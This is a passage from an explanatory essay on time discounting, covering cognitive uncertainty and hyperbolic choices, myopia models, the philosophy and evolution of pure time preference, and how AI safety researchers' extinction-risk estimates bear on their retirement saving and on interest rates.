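If hyperbolic choices are mistakes, people might be partly aware of them. *Cognitive uncertainty* is a person's doubt about whether they have made the best decision given their preferences. Enke and colleagues measured it in two further experiments, one with 645 people and hypothetical money, and one with 500 people and real food-delivery vouchers. After each list of choices, participants were asked how certain they were that their true valuation lay in the range their choices implied. They expressed some doubt about 75% of the money decisions and 83% of the voucher decisions. When they saw the same list twice, they answered differently 60% of the time.

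Decisions were much more hyperbolic when people had doubts about them. As the delay in the money experiment rose from about a month to seven years, the implied yearly loss of value fell by a factor of 4.5 when people had doubts, but only by a factor of 2 when they had none. Decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency showed only a tenth as much decline as the rest, so Enke and colleagues infer that error causes at least 90% of the decline.

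That inference is uncertain because people who are confident and consistent may also differ from others in their tastes. However, doubt also predicted hyperbolic answers when Enke and colleagues compared decisions by the same person. They tested the idea more directly by making the questions harder for another 302 people. They replaced either the sums or the dates with arithmetic, so that $40 became "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and imposed a 25-second limit. Average doubt rose from 22% to 35%, and choices became more hyperbolic. The time limit may have contributed, but a difference in tastes can't explain the result because the rewards hadn't changed.

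In the 2021 experiments, Enke and Graeber unexpectedly told participants that economists in a poll had recommended the most patient option. Participants with doubts were twice as likely as the others to revise their choice in that direction. They may have recognised a mistake, or deferred to experts on a question they found hard.

The link between doubt and weaker responses also appears outside discounting. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) cites more than 30 experiments in which people who were less certain responded less to changes in the terms of a choice.

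### Present bias without a present

Fitting the usual model of present bias to the mirror choices gives a β of 0.85, as if any delay at all took 15% off a reward's value. Since the mirrors involve no delay, this apparent present bias is entirely error. The same fit correctly recovered the 4% loss per step, so the mistakes affected almost only the estimate of β.

In an experiment with a one-year delay, an error of that size would add about 16 percentage points to the observed rate, which is most of the nearly 20 points that mortality, growth and a ρ of 5% left unexplained in typical laboratory rates. With a two-week delay, it would add more than 400 points.

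Economists can avoid the problem by comparing two waits of the same length. For example, they might ask someone what amount today is worth as much as a payment in six months, and then what amount in six months is worth as much as a payment in twelve. If the person takes 20% too much off for any six-month wait, the error affects both answers equally and cancels out of the comparison. If they still discount more for the wait that starts today, that is evidence of present bias.

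By this measure, Enke and colleagues found some present bias. The implied yearly loss of value was 3 to 4 points higher when the wait began immediately, and the difference was unrelated to people's doubts. The corresponding difference in the mirrors went the other way, so calculation errors don't seem to cause present bias. The bias appears to be real in these experiments but much smaller than the shape of the discount function suggests.

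Delaying both payments does not remove calculation error from the measured discount rate. The hyperbolic pattern looked much the same when the earlier payment was a month away. The Danish experiment always set the earlier payment a month away, so it may have avoided present bias but still measured some miscalculation.

### A patient person who can't see far

Poor foresight can produce hyperbolic choices even when a person reasons perfectly. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model someone with no pure time preference who has to imagine what a future reward will be worth. The reward will bring utility u, but when they picture it they get

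s = u + ε

where ε is random noise with an average of zero. Its variance v(t) grows with the delay t, because distant events are harder to picture.

The person also knows that rewards of this kind bring μ on average, with variance σ². A vivid but unreliable picture shouldn't override that experience completely, so their best estimate lies between the two:

estimate = μ + D × (s − μ)

The weight D should make the estimate as accurate as possible. Its average squared error is (1 − D)²σ² + D²v(t), where the first part comes from ignoring what is special about this reward and the second from trusting the noise. The error is smallest when

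D(t) = σ² / (σ² + v(t))

If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, then v(t)/σ² = αt for some constant α, and

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

This is the hyperbolic discount function. The noise averages out across many people, so their average estimate is μ + D(t)(u − μ), or D(t)u when μ is zero. With α at 0.1 a year, a reward that will bring 100 units of utility seems worth 91 when a year away, 50 at ten years and 33 at twenty. A lender who is unsure of a borrower's hazard can discount by the same formula, but here the reward is certain to arrive and only its value is unclear.

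Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole far ahead. Swerving would reduce the driver's utility by 2 units and hitting the hole would reduce it by 4, but most potholes reduce it by only about 1. If σ² is 1 and the variance of the noise at that distance is 9, D is 0.1. The driver's average estimate of the damage is then 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, so they drive on and hit it. An observer who knew how deep the hole was might think the driver cared little about the future.

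Such a person will also change their mind in predictable ways. They will usually prefer 108 units of utility in eleven years to 100 in ten, because the 108 seem worth 51.4 now and the 100 seem worth 50. Ten years later, when the 100 units are available immediately, they will take them, because the 108 are still a year away and seem worth only 98.2. But they would not pay to bind themselves in advance, since they expect to judge the options more accurately later.

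Delay pulls the estimate towards the value of a typical reward, which need not be zero. Suppose rewards of some kind are usually worth 50 units. A reward that will bring 100 seems worth 75 at ten years and never less than 50, so the person still discounts it, but less steeply than if the typical value were zero. A reward that will bring 30 seems worth 40 at ten years, so delay makes it more attractive. Gabaix and Laibson argue that the average is near zero because good and bad events are both common and taking one opportunity usually means giving up another. This is plausible for job offers or holidays, but less so for a promise of $110, since a person who can't picture how they will spend the money still has little reason to value it at nothing.

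In a variant of the model without noise, people overlook some consequences of future events. If an event has N consequences of similar importance and a person thinks of only n, they will respond to n/N of its value on average. Someone who considers three of the ten ways a degree would affect their life will give it a weight of 0.3. If distant events take more effort to think through, people will consider fewer of their consequences, and the weight will fall with the delay.

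### Whether better forecasters look more patient

In this model, α depends on how well a person forecasts, so two people with identical tastes can have different discount rates. If someone pictures a reward four times independently and averages the results, the variance of the noise falls to a quarter. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.025 in this way raises the weight on a reward ten years away from 0.50 to 0.80. An AI that copied a person's tastes exactly but forecast better would look more patient than the person does.

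Gabaix and Laibson cite a good deal of evidence that fits their account. People with higher IQ scores discount less, and people with more time to think about how to schedule unpleasant work choose more patiently. Monkeys discount by about 10% *per second* in an abstract task on a screen but very little when a task with the same timing resembles foraging. We would also expect much of this if people struggled with calculation instead of foresight, and the IQ correlation could reflect income or access to credit.

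Direct tests are fewer and less decisive. Chen (2021), in *Cognitive Load and Discounting*, gave people a distracting mental load and found that it widened the gap between their impatience over gains and over losses, as she had predicted from the model. Aliaev (2025) tried to improve foresight with a one-sentence prompt in a classroom experiment with 210 first-year students in Budapest. Before choosing between a sum now and a larger one in two weeks, some students were asked to think carefully about what the money would make possible. They were more patient by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Aliaev thinks the prompt was too weak for such small stakes and a short delay, but the result is equally consistent with the prompt having no effect.

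People whom Enke and Graeber distracted with an addition task became more impatient over short delays and *less* impatient over very long ones. This counts against the simplest version of the model, in which μ is zero and more noise should lower the weight on a reward at every delay. A pull towards a middling value explains both changes. The mirrors are also a problem for the model, because they involve no future to foresee. Poor foresight may still matter for careers and pensions, where consequences are hard to see, but it probably isn't the main reason for hyperbolic choices about stated sums of money.

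### Confusion and carelessness

The mirror method has attracted strong criticism, mostly for its use on risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, with riskless mirrors, such as 10% of $25 for certain. People made similar mistakes about both. But an analysis on the blog Data Colada found that 75% of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, while the median valuation of the lotteries still showed the usual distortions. *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (Oprea, 2025) argues that the original result still holds in this group when comparing means instead of medians.

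In new experiments on risk with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (*When Are Decisions Improvable?*, 2026) found that many participants mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones. When a red box reminded people that a task involved no risk, their answers to the two kinds of task became much less similar. Others may have understood the difference but used their attitude to risk as a shortcut to avoid arithmetic. In either case, mistakes on the riskless tasks wouldn't show that the choices about lotteries were mistakes.

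Bernheim and colleagues didn't test delay, where confusion is a less convincing explanation. The 86% figure comes from comparing only the task each person did first, so people who valued mirrors had not yet seen a question about waiting, and the instructions repeatedly said that the payment was immediate. The correlation of 0.34 is more open to doubt because it depends on people doing both tasks, and some may have carried habits from one to the other.

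Carelessness is harder to rule out as an explanation. Fifty dollars shrunk once is worth $48, near the top of the list of possible answers, and fifty dollars shrunk 84 times is worth $1.62, near the bottom. Someone who picks a row at random will usually land in between, which looks like high impatience at short delays and low impatience at long ones. Careless people would do this in both tasks, which could also produce some of the correlation. This still supports the claim that hyperbolic answers contain a lot of error, but people may make that error only when filling in lists, and not when deciding how much to save. Experiments using the convex budgets described earlier, which don't involve lists, often find no present bias.

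Cognitive uncertainty also has critics. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident about a choice between lotteries, the main reason in half of the answers was not knowing what the lottery would pay. In only 22% was the main reason one that implied the choice might be a poor one. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the cases where the unknown payout was the main reason, people said it made the best decision hard to identify, not merely that they didn't know what they would get.

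Enke and Graeber concede that doubt doesn't always indicate a mistake and that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. They maintain that hyperbolic discounting of money is a mistake because the evidence from doubt, inconsistency, mirrors and harder questions all supports that conclusion. This defence is reasonable, although careless answers could contribute to at least the last three results.

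### Food and effort

Choices about money may reveal little about when people want to consume things. The voucher experiment partly addresses this, because each voucher paid for restaurant food and was valid for only seven days. The choices were again hyperbolic. The estimate of β was 0.85 when people had doubts but 0.95 when they had none, which leaves little present bias that could be due to tastes. The test is only partial because a voucher for next week's takeaway is less tempting than a meal in front of a hungry person.

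Present bias is easier to find when people schedule unpleasant work, which they can't borrow or save as they can money. Enke and colleagues suggest that these choices are no easier to calculate, so they may contain the same errors. But such errors can't explain a change of mind about the same two dates. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and once when the work was about to start. Workers moved more of it to the later week in the second choice, although the calculation was the same. Gabaix and Laibson's model could account for this shift, since people may picture the tedium more clearly as it approaches. The model less easily explains Reddinger's main result, that present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect, which looks more like the certainty effect.

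## Pure time preference: what is left

Removing mortality, growth, doubts about payment and mistakes from an observed discount rate should leave pure time preference, ρ. In a thought experiment that isolates ρ, a person is certain to be alive and healthy next year, with the same income, tastes and company as this year. They can have an extra week of holiday in either year. Nobody can cancel it, and they will enjoy it equally whenever it comes. If 100 units of enjoyment this year are worth as much to them as 103 next year, their ρ is about 3%.

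Shane Frederick put a similar question to 228 people in 1999. They imagined a job with good days and bad days, and said how many extra good days in a later year would be as attractive as 20 this year. The average answers were 21 for the following year and 40 for five years ahead, which Frederick and colleagues convert to rates of 5% and 15% a year. Good days are closer to units of enjoyment than dollars are, and people can't save them to earn interest. But respondents may have doubted they would still have the job in five years. Frederick and colleagues also suspect that people want each year to be better than the one before, which would lower the one-year rate.

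### Holding everything else fixed

Waiting for an event can be pleasant or unpleasant, so it is hard to change the event's date and nothing else. Suppose a person's ρ is 5%, a holiday is worth 100 units to them, and a year of looking forward to it is worth another 8. Next year's holiday is then worth 95 + 8 = 103 units now, so they will put it off. If the event is a painful operation with a disutility of 100 units, and a year of dread adds 8, the disutility of waiting is 95 + 8 = 103, so they will have it immediately. Both choices imply a negative discount rate, although their ρ is 5%. Frederick and colleagues report that in many studies a substantial share of people prefer to take a loss at once.

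Waiting can also hurt. The economist Nassau Senior wrote in 1836 that abstaining from an enjoyment within reach is among the most painful exertions of the will. A person who takes the holiday now may be avoiding that discomfort, even if they value next year's enjoyment as much as this year's. Tastes also change, so a carnation may matter to someone at their high school dance and never again.

Frederick and colleagues suggest counting a reason as time preference only if it changes the weight a person gives to utility at some moment, not how much utility they expect. Under this rule, anticipation, dread and changing tastes don't count. Appetite is harder to classify. If hunger makes a meal more enjoyable, eating now brings more utility, so the effect isn't time preference. Frederick and colleagues would count it as time preference if people only wanted the meal more and didn't enjoy it more.

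The thought experiment also works better if both holidays are well in the future, because present bias then doesn't affect the choice. Someone with a β of 0.9 and no other discounting gives next year's pleasures 10% less weight than this afternoon's, but doesn't care whether a holiday comes in ten years or eleven, whereas someone with a ρ of 10% prefers the tenth year to the eleventh as strongly as this year to next.

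### Caring less about a future self

A person might also care less about next year's holiday because they feel that somebody slightly different will be taking it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological connections, such as shared hopes, plans, loves and ideals, tie people to their later selves. These connections weaken over the years, and if what gives people reason to care about their future is weaker, he wrote, "it cannot be irrational to care less".

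This differs from pure time preference because it depends on how much a person changes rather than how long they wait. Someone who expects a religious conversion next month might care little about the month after, while someone who expects never to change might care as much about age 70 as about age 40.

*On Intertemporal Selfishness* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2011) tested whether such beliefs affect patience. A week or two before graduation, 141 university students read either that leaving college transforms a person's core identity or that it hardly affects it. They then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, with a chance of receiving one of their choices. Students who expected to change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for those who expected to stay the same.

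People who expect to change may also worry that they will no longer want the gift. In another experiment, Bartels and Urminsky let some of the 118 participants put off choosing a shop until the certificate became valid. This option made people more patient, but reading about an unstable identity reduced patience by about the same amount whether or not they had it.

Another experiment, with 71 adults, separated connectedness from present bias. Some judged how easily they could think of two reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year, and others judged this for ten. Ten sounds difficult, which made people doubt that their identity would stay stable. After accounting for present bias, Bartels and Urminsky estimated that the two-reason group weighted a reward a year away at 0.82 (a yearly discount rate of about 22%), and the ten-reason group at 0.70 (about 43%).

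The samples were small, and an earlier study by Frederick found no relation between people's discount rates and how similar they felt to their future selves. When Bartels and Urminsky measured connectedness in 57 students without manipulating it, its correlation with patience three weeks later was only 0.29. Connectedness probably affects patience, but it leaves much unexplained. Even students who had just read that their identity was fixed wanted an extra $51 to wait a year for $120, a rate of about 43%.

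### The argument that it is irrational

Many philosophers think a person in the thought experiment should be indifferent between the two years. Their main argument has three premises:

1. Rational preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences.
2. If two pleasures differ only in how soon they come, the difference is arbitrary.
3. Someone with a positive ρ prefers the earlier pleasure at least partly because it is earlier.

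If all three are true, a positive ρ is irrational. Meghan Sullivan defends the ban on arbitrary differences in her book *Time Biases* (2018). The claim that nearness is arbitrary is much older, and Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls both made it without objecting to discounting for risk. Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. Rawls agreed in 1971 that a mere difference in time is not a rational reason to care more or less about something.

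One objection is that some arbitrary preferences are harmless. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, discusses a person who has equally good opera tickets for this month and next, and is inclined to go this month. They have no reason for this preference, but it hardly seems irrational. But the example shows only that nearness may break a tie. A person with a ρ of 4% would choose a performance worth 97 units this year over one worth 100 next year, and giving up enjoyment for an arbitrary reason is harder to defend.

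The premise that nearness is arbitrary rests mostly on intuition, and it implies more than many people want to accept. If position in time is arbitrary, then so is preferring a painful operation to be behind us rather than ahead of us, a preference most of us have and few philosophers object to. Greene and Sullivan accept this in *Against Time Bias* (2015), and conclude that anyone who rejects a bias towards the near should be neutral about time altogether. Someone who is sure that it makes sense to want pain to be over could instead conclude that position in time sometimes matters. We commonly accept some ways of caring about time and not others, but Podgorski remarks in *Rationality and Time Bias* (2024) that these judgments are surprisingly hard to justify.

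Callender attacks the remaining premise by questioning whether anyone has a pure time preference. People age, know that they will die and expect their tastes to change, so other things always change for them as time passes. A person for whom delay had none of these associations would be so unlike us that we could learn little from their preferences about how to discount.

Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, replies that a person can prefer something partly because it is sooner, even if they have other reasons too. Someone might prefer a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is more likely to give them food poisoning. The low price doesn't make the second reason any better. Similarly, a person might choose one cookie now over two tomorrow partly because tomorrow's might be stale and partly because now is sooner. We can still ask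 whether "sooner" is a good reason. This seems right, but it leaves open whether nearness influences anyone. Greene thinks it plausibly does, but agrees with Callender that experiments have not proved it.

Philosophers also object that time preference leaves people worse off. Latham et al. (*Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*) call these "upshot arguments", to distinguish them from arguments about arbitrariness. Greene uses both, arguing that a person who takes 97 units now over 100 later is choosing, for an arbitrary reason, what they themselves expect to be a worse life.

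But this assumes that how good a life is depends only on the total pleasure in it, not on when the pleasure comes. Someone who values having pleasures early can admit that they will have less pleasure in total but deny that the total is all they care about. They may still regret their choices later. Callender describes a steep discounter who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and wakes up on Monday with unpaid bills. The regret shows that their Monday self disagrees with their Friday self, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

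People who lived forever and were completely neutral about time could end up never spending anything. If they could earn a positive return, and extra spending never became less useful to them, they would always gain by waiting another year. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Greene would allow immortals a very slight bias towards the near future to avoid it. Mortals don't need this exception, since they eventually run out of years to spend in.

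### The argument that it is a permissible taste

The opposing argument is that rationality requires a person's preferences to be consistent but doesn't determine what they should prefer. On this view, wanting pleasures sooner isn't inconsistent in itself, so rationality allows any ρ.

Economists usually accept this if ρ is constant. They commonly take a 1955 result by Robert Strotz to show that only discounting at a constant rate keeps people from changing their minds as time passes. A trader who could predict such a change of mind might profit from it.

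Callender doesn't think even this kind of change of mind is irrational. The trader would have to know when the person will change their mind and at what price, and people rarely meet such traders. People also have good reasons to change their minds. We would think it strange if someone bought a bright orange car only because they had wanted one ten years earlier. Callender cites a study in rural Nigeria that asked people about the same payments on two occasions. About 43% changed their minds, but roughly half of them had answered as constant discounters would on each occasion. Changes of this kind were associated with a shortage of cash after an unexpected loss of income, which is a sensible reason to want money sooner.

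Greene agrees that requiring a constant rate makes little sense. An argument that nearness in time is arbitrary doesn't support a constant ρ above zero, just as an argument that all taxation is theft doesn't support a flat tax. If different people may have different values of ρ, it is also unclear why one person must keep the same value for life. On this view, either ρ should be zero or people may discount however they like, and which is right depends on whether we can ever criticise what someone prefers.

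Greene's food poisoning example is a good reason to think we can sometimes criticize a preference, but it doesn't settle whether ρ deserves the same criticism. Wanting food poisoning for its own sake is baffling, while almost everyone knows what it is like to want a pleasure sooner. That familiarity is only weak evidence that the preference is reasonable, since calculation errors are familiar too. But most people who misjudge compound interest will accept the correction once they see the arithmetic. Someone might understand every step of the argument for neutrality and still want the holiday this year. Calling that preference a mistake requires a standard of rationality that the person may not share.

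### An inheritance from dangerous times

Natural selection might have given people a positive ρ. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, consider when selection favours having a child later instead of sooner. Let x_τ be the average number of children a living person has at age τ, m the mortality rate and n the growth rate of the population. In the long run these satisfy

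1 = Σ x_τ e^(−(n + m)τ)

Later births count for less because the parent may die first, which adds the mortality rate, m, to the discount rate. The population also keeps growing, so each later child is a smaller share of it, which adds the growth rate, n. Selection therefore favours people who discount future births at the rate n + m. With mortality of 2% and growth of 1%, a gene that delays births by ten years will spread only if it leads to at least 35% more of them.

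Robson and Samuelson assume that people's preferences about food, shelter and status evolved to serve reproduction, and so have the same discount rate. Mortality among hunter-gatherers rises from about 1% a year at age ten to 4% at sixty, and the human population barely grew over most of prehistory. The formula therefore predicts a rate of 1% to 4%, far below what most experiments find.

Disasters that strike everyone at once could explain some of the gap. Suppose mortality is 2% and population growth is 2% in ordinary years, but about once in fifty years an epidemic kills almost two-thirds of people at every age. The population doesn't grow in the long run, and average mortality, including the epidemics, is about 3.3%. But selection favours a discount rate of 4%, the sum of mortality and growth in an ordinary year, because an epidemic that hits all ages equally doesn't change the best time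 to have children.

Other evolutionary arguments give similar figures. Acharya and Balvers (2001), in *Optimal Lifetime Utility When Time Preference Depends on Survival Probabilities*, assume that people evolved to live as long as possible. If consumption protects health equally well at every age, the discount rate is one divided by the years a person can expect to live. Hunter-gatherers who survived early childhood had perhaps 30 to 35 years left, which implies about 3%. They note that Alan Rogers obtained a slightly lower figure in 1994, from population growth, the length of a generation and the fact that a child carries half of a parent's genes.

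People could then have an inborn ρ of about 3% because their ancestors often died young, even though they would feel it as a plain preference for getting things sooner. But ancestral mortality is only part of the explanation. In Robson and Samuelson's model, if mortality rises by one percentage point and the pattern of births stays the same, population growth falls by one point and the discount rate doesn't change. People in a growing population would discount even if nobody died before the end of their reproductive years.

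If this history is right, people have a reason to check whether they are counting the risk of death twice. A 30-year-old American has about a 0.13% chance of dying within a year. If they allow for that risk explicitly and also discount at an inherited 3% a year, they give a pleasure ten years away a weight of 0.73, although they are almost 99% likely to be alive for it. Someone who thought their impatience was only caution about death should want to correct this.

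The evolutionary origin of pure time preference weakens the defence of ρ that appeals to people's feeling that sooner is better. If people would feel this whether or not it were true, the feeling is poor evidence for it. The origin doesn't show that someone who simply likes having things sooner is mistaken. Parents' love for their children evolved too, and few people think they should give it up for that reason. But an evolutionary origin doesn't give the preference any special authority either, because selection favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they make people's lives better.

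### A quantity or a remainder

Frederick and colleagues concluded in 2002 that most measured discounting was not time preference. Their example is a 1989 experiment that found discount rates of 9% to 60%. Respondents imagined that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds. The respondents had lived through three-digit inflation, and the instructions reminded them that their answers might depend on their future assets. Distrust, inflation and expected wealth might explain everything the experiment measured. Frederick and colleagues suspected that many choices would imply much lower rates, "possibly even zero", if researchers controlled for such influences.

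Later work partly supports them. Correcting for the curvature of utility lowered the Danish estimate of the discount rate from 25% to 10%, and the direct method gave 6.5% for money and 2.2% for health. These figures are all above zero, but each still includes some hazard, growth or error.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of these corrections. Frederick and Daniel Read asked people what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000, which implies a rate of 17% a year. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50, which implies 2%. In another experiment, one group priced a $100 restaurant certificate that was valid immediately, and another priced one that would become valid in six months. The two groups offered about the same amount. But when people were asked to price the delay itself,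 those with the immediate certificate wanted $23 to wait.

Frederick and colleagues also doubt that ρ is a single trait. If it were, people who discounted money steeply should usually discount health steeply too, but studies had found only weak correlations between discount rates for money and health, and almost none between rates for gains and losses. In one early study, answers about money also didn't predict whether people smoked, exercised or wore seat belts. These results don't rule out a common ρ. Someone may skip exercise because they are busy earning money for retirement, or because they don't believe it works. But the results make it risky to estimate a person's ρ from one kind of choice and apply it to another.

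The thought experiment at least gives ρ a clear meaning, and a person who considers it carefully may have a definite answer. Subtraction instead measures whatever the economist's model doesn't explain. That remainder changes whenever someone adds a new influence to the model, and it can disappear in Bommier's model, where people fear a short life. It would be better evidence of ρ if different ways of removing the other influences left roughly the same number, but so far they haven't. The 4% left over for the lender to a shaky firm could therefore contain no pure time preference, or the lender's true ρ could be higher than 4% if they enjoy looking forward to being repaid.

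## What behaviour alone can and cannot reveal

An economist who watched the lender make a thousand more loans to the same firm could estimate the lender's 12% discount rate very precisely, but not how much of it was pure time preference (ρ), because each loan depends only on the sum of the rate's parts. If ρ were one point higher and the hazard of default one point lower, the lender would make exactly the same loans. Separating the parts requires a different kind of evidence, such as a choice in which only one of them changes.

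### Growth minus discounting

Tannira and Bettencourt put the problem in a general form. Suppose a reward will be worth R(t) if a person collects it at time t, and they give it a weight of G(t). Its value to them now is V(t) = R(t) × G(t). If R grows at the rate γ_R and G falls at the rate γ_G, V grows at the rate

γ_R − γ_G

The person should wait as long as γ_R − γ_G is positive. When the reward is money, γ_R is the rate of return minus ηg, and γ_G is the rate of pure time preference, ρ, plus the hazards of death and non-payment. Here g is the growth rate of the person's consumption, and η measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

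Whether someone invests depends only on the difference between their discount rate and the return they expect, so adding the same amount to both leaves the choice unchanged. Someone who turns down an investment that promises 5% a year may discount at 6%, or may discount at 2% and expect the investment to return only 1%. An observer cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

An observer can easily miss things that slow a reward's growth. Food spoils, so people should seem to discount it more steeply than money even if γ_G is the same for both. The observer can also miss risk. Tannira and Bettencourt show that wealth growing at an average rate m with volatility σ is worth as much to a person as wealth growing for certain at m − ησ²/2. With η = 2 and a volatility of 20%, a risky investment with an average return of 7% is therefore no better than a safe one at 3%. If the person refuses it, an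 observer who overlooks the risk will conclude that they discount at more than 7%, although any rate above 3% would explain the refusal.

The same mistake can make one group look more patient than another. In one example, four workers face the same mortality and have no other reason to discount, but their wages rise on different schedules. Each retires when the growth rate of their reward falls to the hazard of death. The more educated workers retire later because their wages level off later, and all four retire between 62 and 67. Someone who saw only the retirement ages might conclude that the more educated workers had a lower rate of pure time preference (ρ). The example is only an illustration, since it requires a hazard of death at 65 of about 0.7% a year, below the 1% to 1.6% in life tables.

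### Retirement saving and AI

In late 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and whether the risk had changed how they saved. According to Mint, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%. He has not paid into his retirement account since he left Google about a decade ago. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* quotes him as telling The Atlantic, "I just don't expect the world to be around." Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of extinction within a century at 99.9% unless humanity changes course, but he still saves for retirement.

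Soares's and Yampolskiy's estimates imply almost the same hazard if the risk is constant, although Yampolskiy's sounds much more pessimistic. A 50% chance over ten years is a hazard of ln(2)/10, or 6.9% a year, and a 99.9% chance over a hundred years is ln(1000)/100, also 6.9%. Either way, humanity has about a one in eight chance of lasting thirty years. Soares's estimate has no upper limit, so his hazard may be higher, but the stated probabilities don't explain why one man saves and the other doesn't.

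Diminishing marginal utility might justify saving even when the person is unlikely to survive to retirement. At a real return of 5%, a dollar saved today becomes $4.48 in thirty years. With a one in eight chance of living to spend it, that is worth 56 cents on average, so saving is worthwhile only if a dollar will be at least 1.8 times as useful then as now. If η is 2 and ρ is zero, this condition is met when the person would otherwise have to live on less than 75% of what they spend today. Someone with no pension should therefore keep saving, while someone who already has a large one should stop. Yampolskiy gives a reason of this kind. According to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, he told Business Insider that he would prefer not to be poor if humanity does survive. Soares still has the account from his Google years, but how much that affects his decision is unknown.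 He also stopped contributing a decade ago, when his estimate of the risk may have been different.

The timing of the risk matters as much as its size. If a person thought extinction had a 50% chance of happening in the next ten years and no chance after that, they would have a 50% chance of reaching retirement, and a saved dollar would be worth $2.24 on average. With η at 2, it would be worth saving unless they expected to spend at least 50% more in retirement than they do now.

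Elon Musk recommends the same behaviour as Soares for the opposite reason. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* quotes his prediction that "super intelligent abundance" will make it pointless to save for the distant future. The relevant term here is the growth term, ηg, but g must be the saver's own, and Olivia Mitchell of Wharton's pension research centre objects that greater wealth from AI may not reach everybody.

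A two-period example shows how similar these reasons for discounting look to someone who sees only behaviour. Three people can each put $1,000 into an account that will pay $4,000 in thirty years. All have η = 1, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when they spend twice as much.

| | Chance of being alive in 30 years | Consumption then, compared with now | Weight on utility then | Value today of the $4,000 |
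|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 1/8 | the same | 1 | $500 |
| Optimist | 1 | 8 times as much | 1 | $500 |
| Impatient person | 1 | the same | 1/8 | $500 |

All three refuse, but would accept if the account paid more than $8,000. Offers at other dates don't tell them apart if the hazard, the growth rate and ρ are constant, because the value of a later dollar then falls by 6.9% a year for each of them.

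A different offer would identify the optimist. Suppose each person can give up 1% of this year's consumption to raise one year's consumption by 2% three decades from now. With η = 1, a 2% gain brings the same utility however rich a person is, so the optimist accepts. The other two discount the later gain to an eighth of its value and refuse. The pessimist and the impatient person still behave identically. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask how long they expect to live.

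### Savers who look patient

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe or extinction at 15% over the next several decades. Mint reports that he is saving more because AI could eliminate jobs and make his future income less certain. Suppose someone with similar views has an 85% chance of surviving thirty years and expects to be spending half as much by then. With η = 1, a dollar in thirty years is worth 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 times as much to them as a dollar today, a discount rate of −1.8% a year. An observer who assumed a steady income and no risk of extinction would think this person cared more about the future than the present.

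Gleave's choice of investments reveals something about his view of AI that the amount he saves does not. According to Dagens PS, he owns shares in AI infrastructure companies, including CoreWeave and Micron, and keeps about half of his portfolio in broad global indices. This fits the view that AI will be important. But even a complete list of his investments wouldn't reveal how likely he thinks extinction is, because extinction would make every asset worthless. The risk is a reason to save less overall, not to prefer one share to another.

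Saving can also bring an immediate benefit, such as peace of mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI analyst, puts the chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime at about 70%. He still plans for retirement, partly for his own and his family's peace of mind. An observer who ignored that benefit would overestimate how much weight he gives to his later years.

Some people who seem to neglect the future are preparing for it in another way. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he wasn't paying into his retirement account because he wanted money he could reach in a disaster. Tangermann later reported that Hendrycks expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired. Either reason would explain the lack of contributions, but someone with the first might have large savings elsewhere. In the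 Marketplace report, Sharon Korinek and her economist husband Anton had stopped saving for their children's college education and were spending more on holidays. They did so because they thought they would have one less thing to pay for, not because they had become less concerned about the future.

### Interest rates

Financial markets present the same ambiguity. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that traders who expected advanced AI soon would push up long-term real interest rates, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or kill everyone. Either way, people would want to spend more now, so they would save less and borrow more.

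The real interest rate alone can't show whether traders expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. Under the Ramsey rule with a hazard, r = ρ + h + ηg, the rate is 3% when ρ is 1%, h is zero, η is 2 and expected growth is 1%. It rises to 11% if traders come to expect growth of 5%. It also rises to 11% if they instead come to expect an extinction hazard of 8% a year, with growth still at 1%.

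A low discount rate is more informative than a high one. If none of the terms that make up the rate is negative, a rate of 3% means that each is 3% or less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore treat low long-term interest rates as evidence that traders expect neither extinction nor explosive growth soon. This reasoning is weaker for individuals, since someone who fears losing their job has a negative growth term that could offset a large hazard. It is also limited for markets, because interest rates respond to government borrowing and many other things, and traders might not act on a fear of extinction even if they had one.

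### Inferring goals from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that computers use to infer what someone wants from what they do. These methods produce a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out how much of the reward function unlimited observation could reveal.

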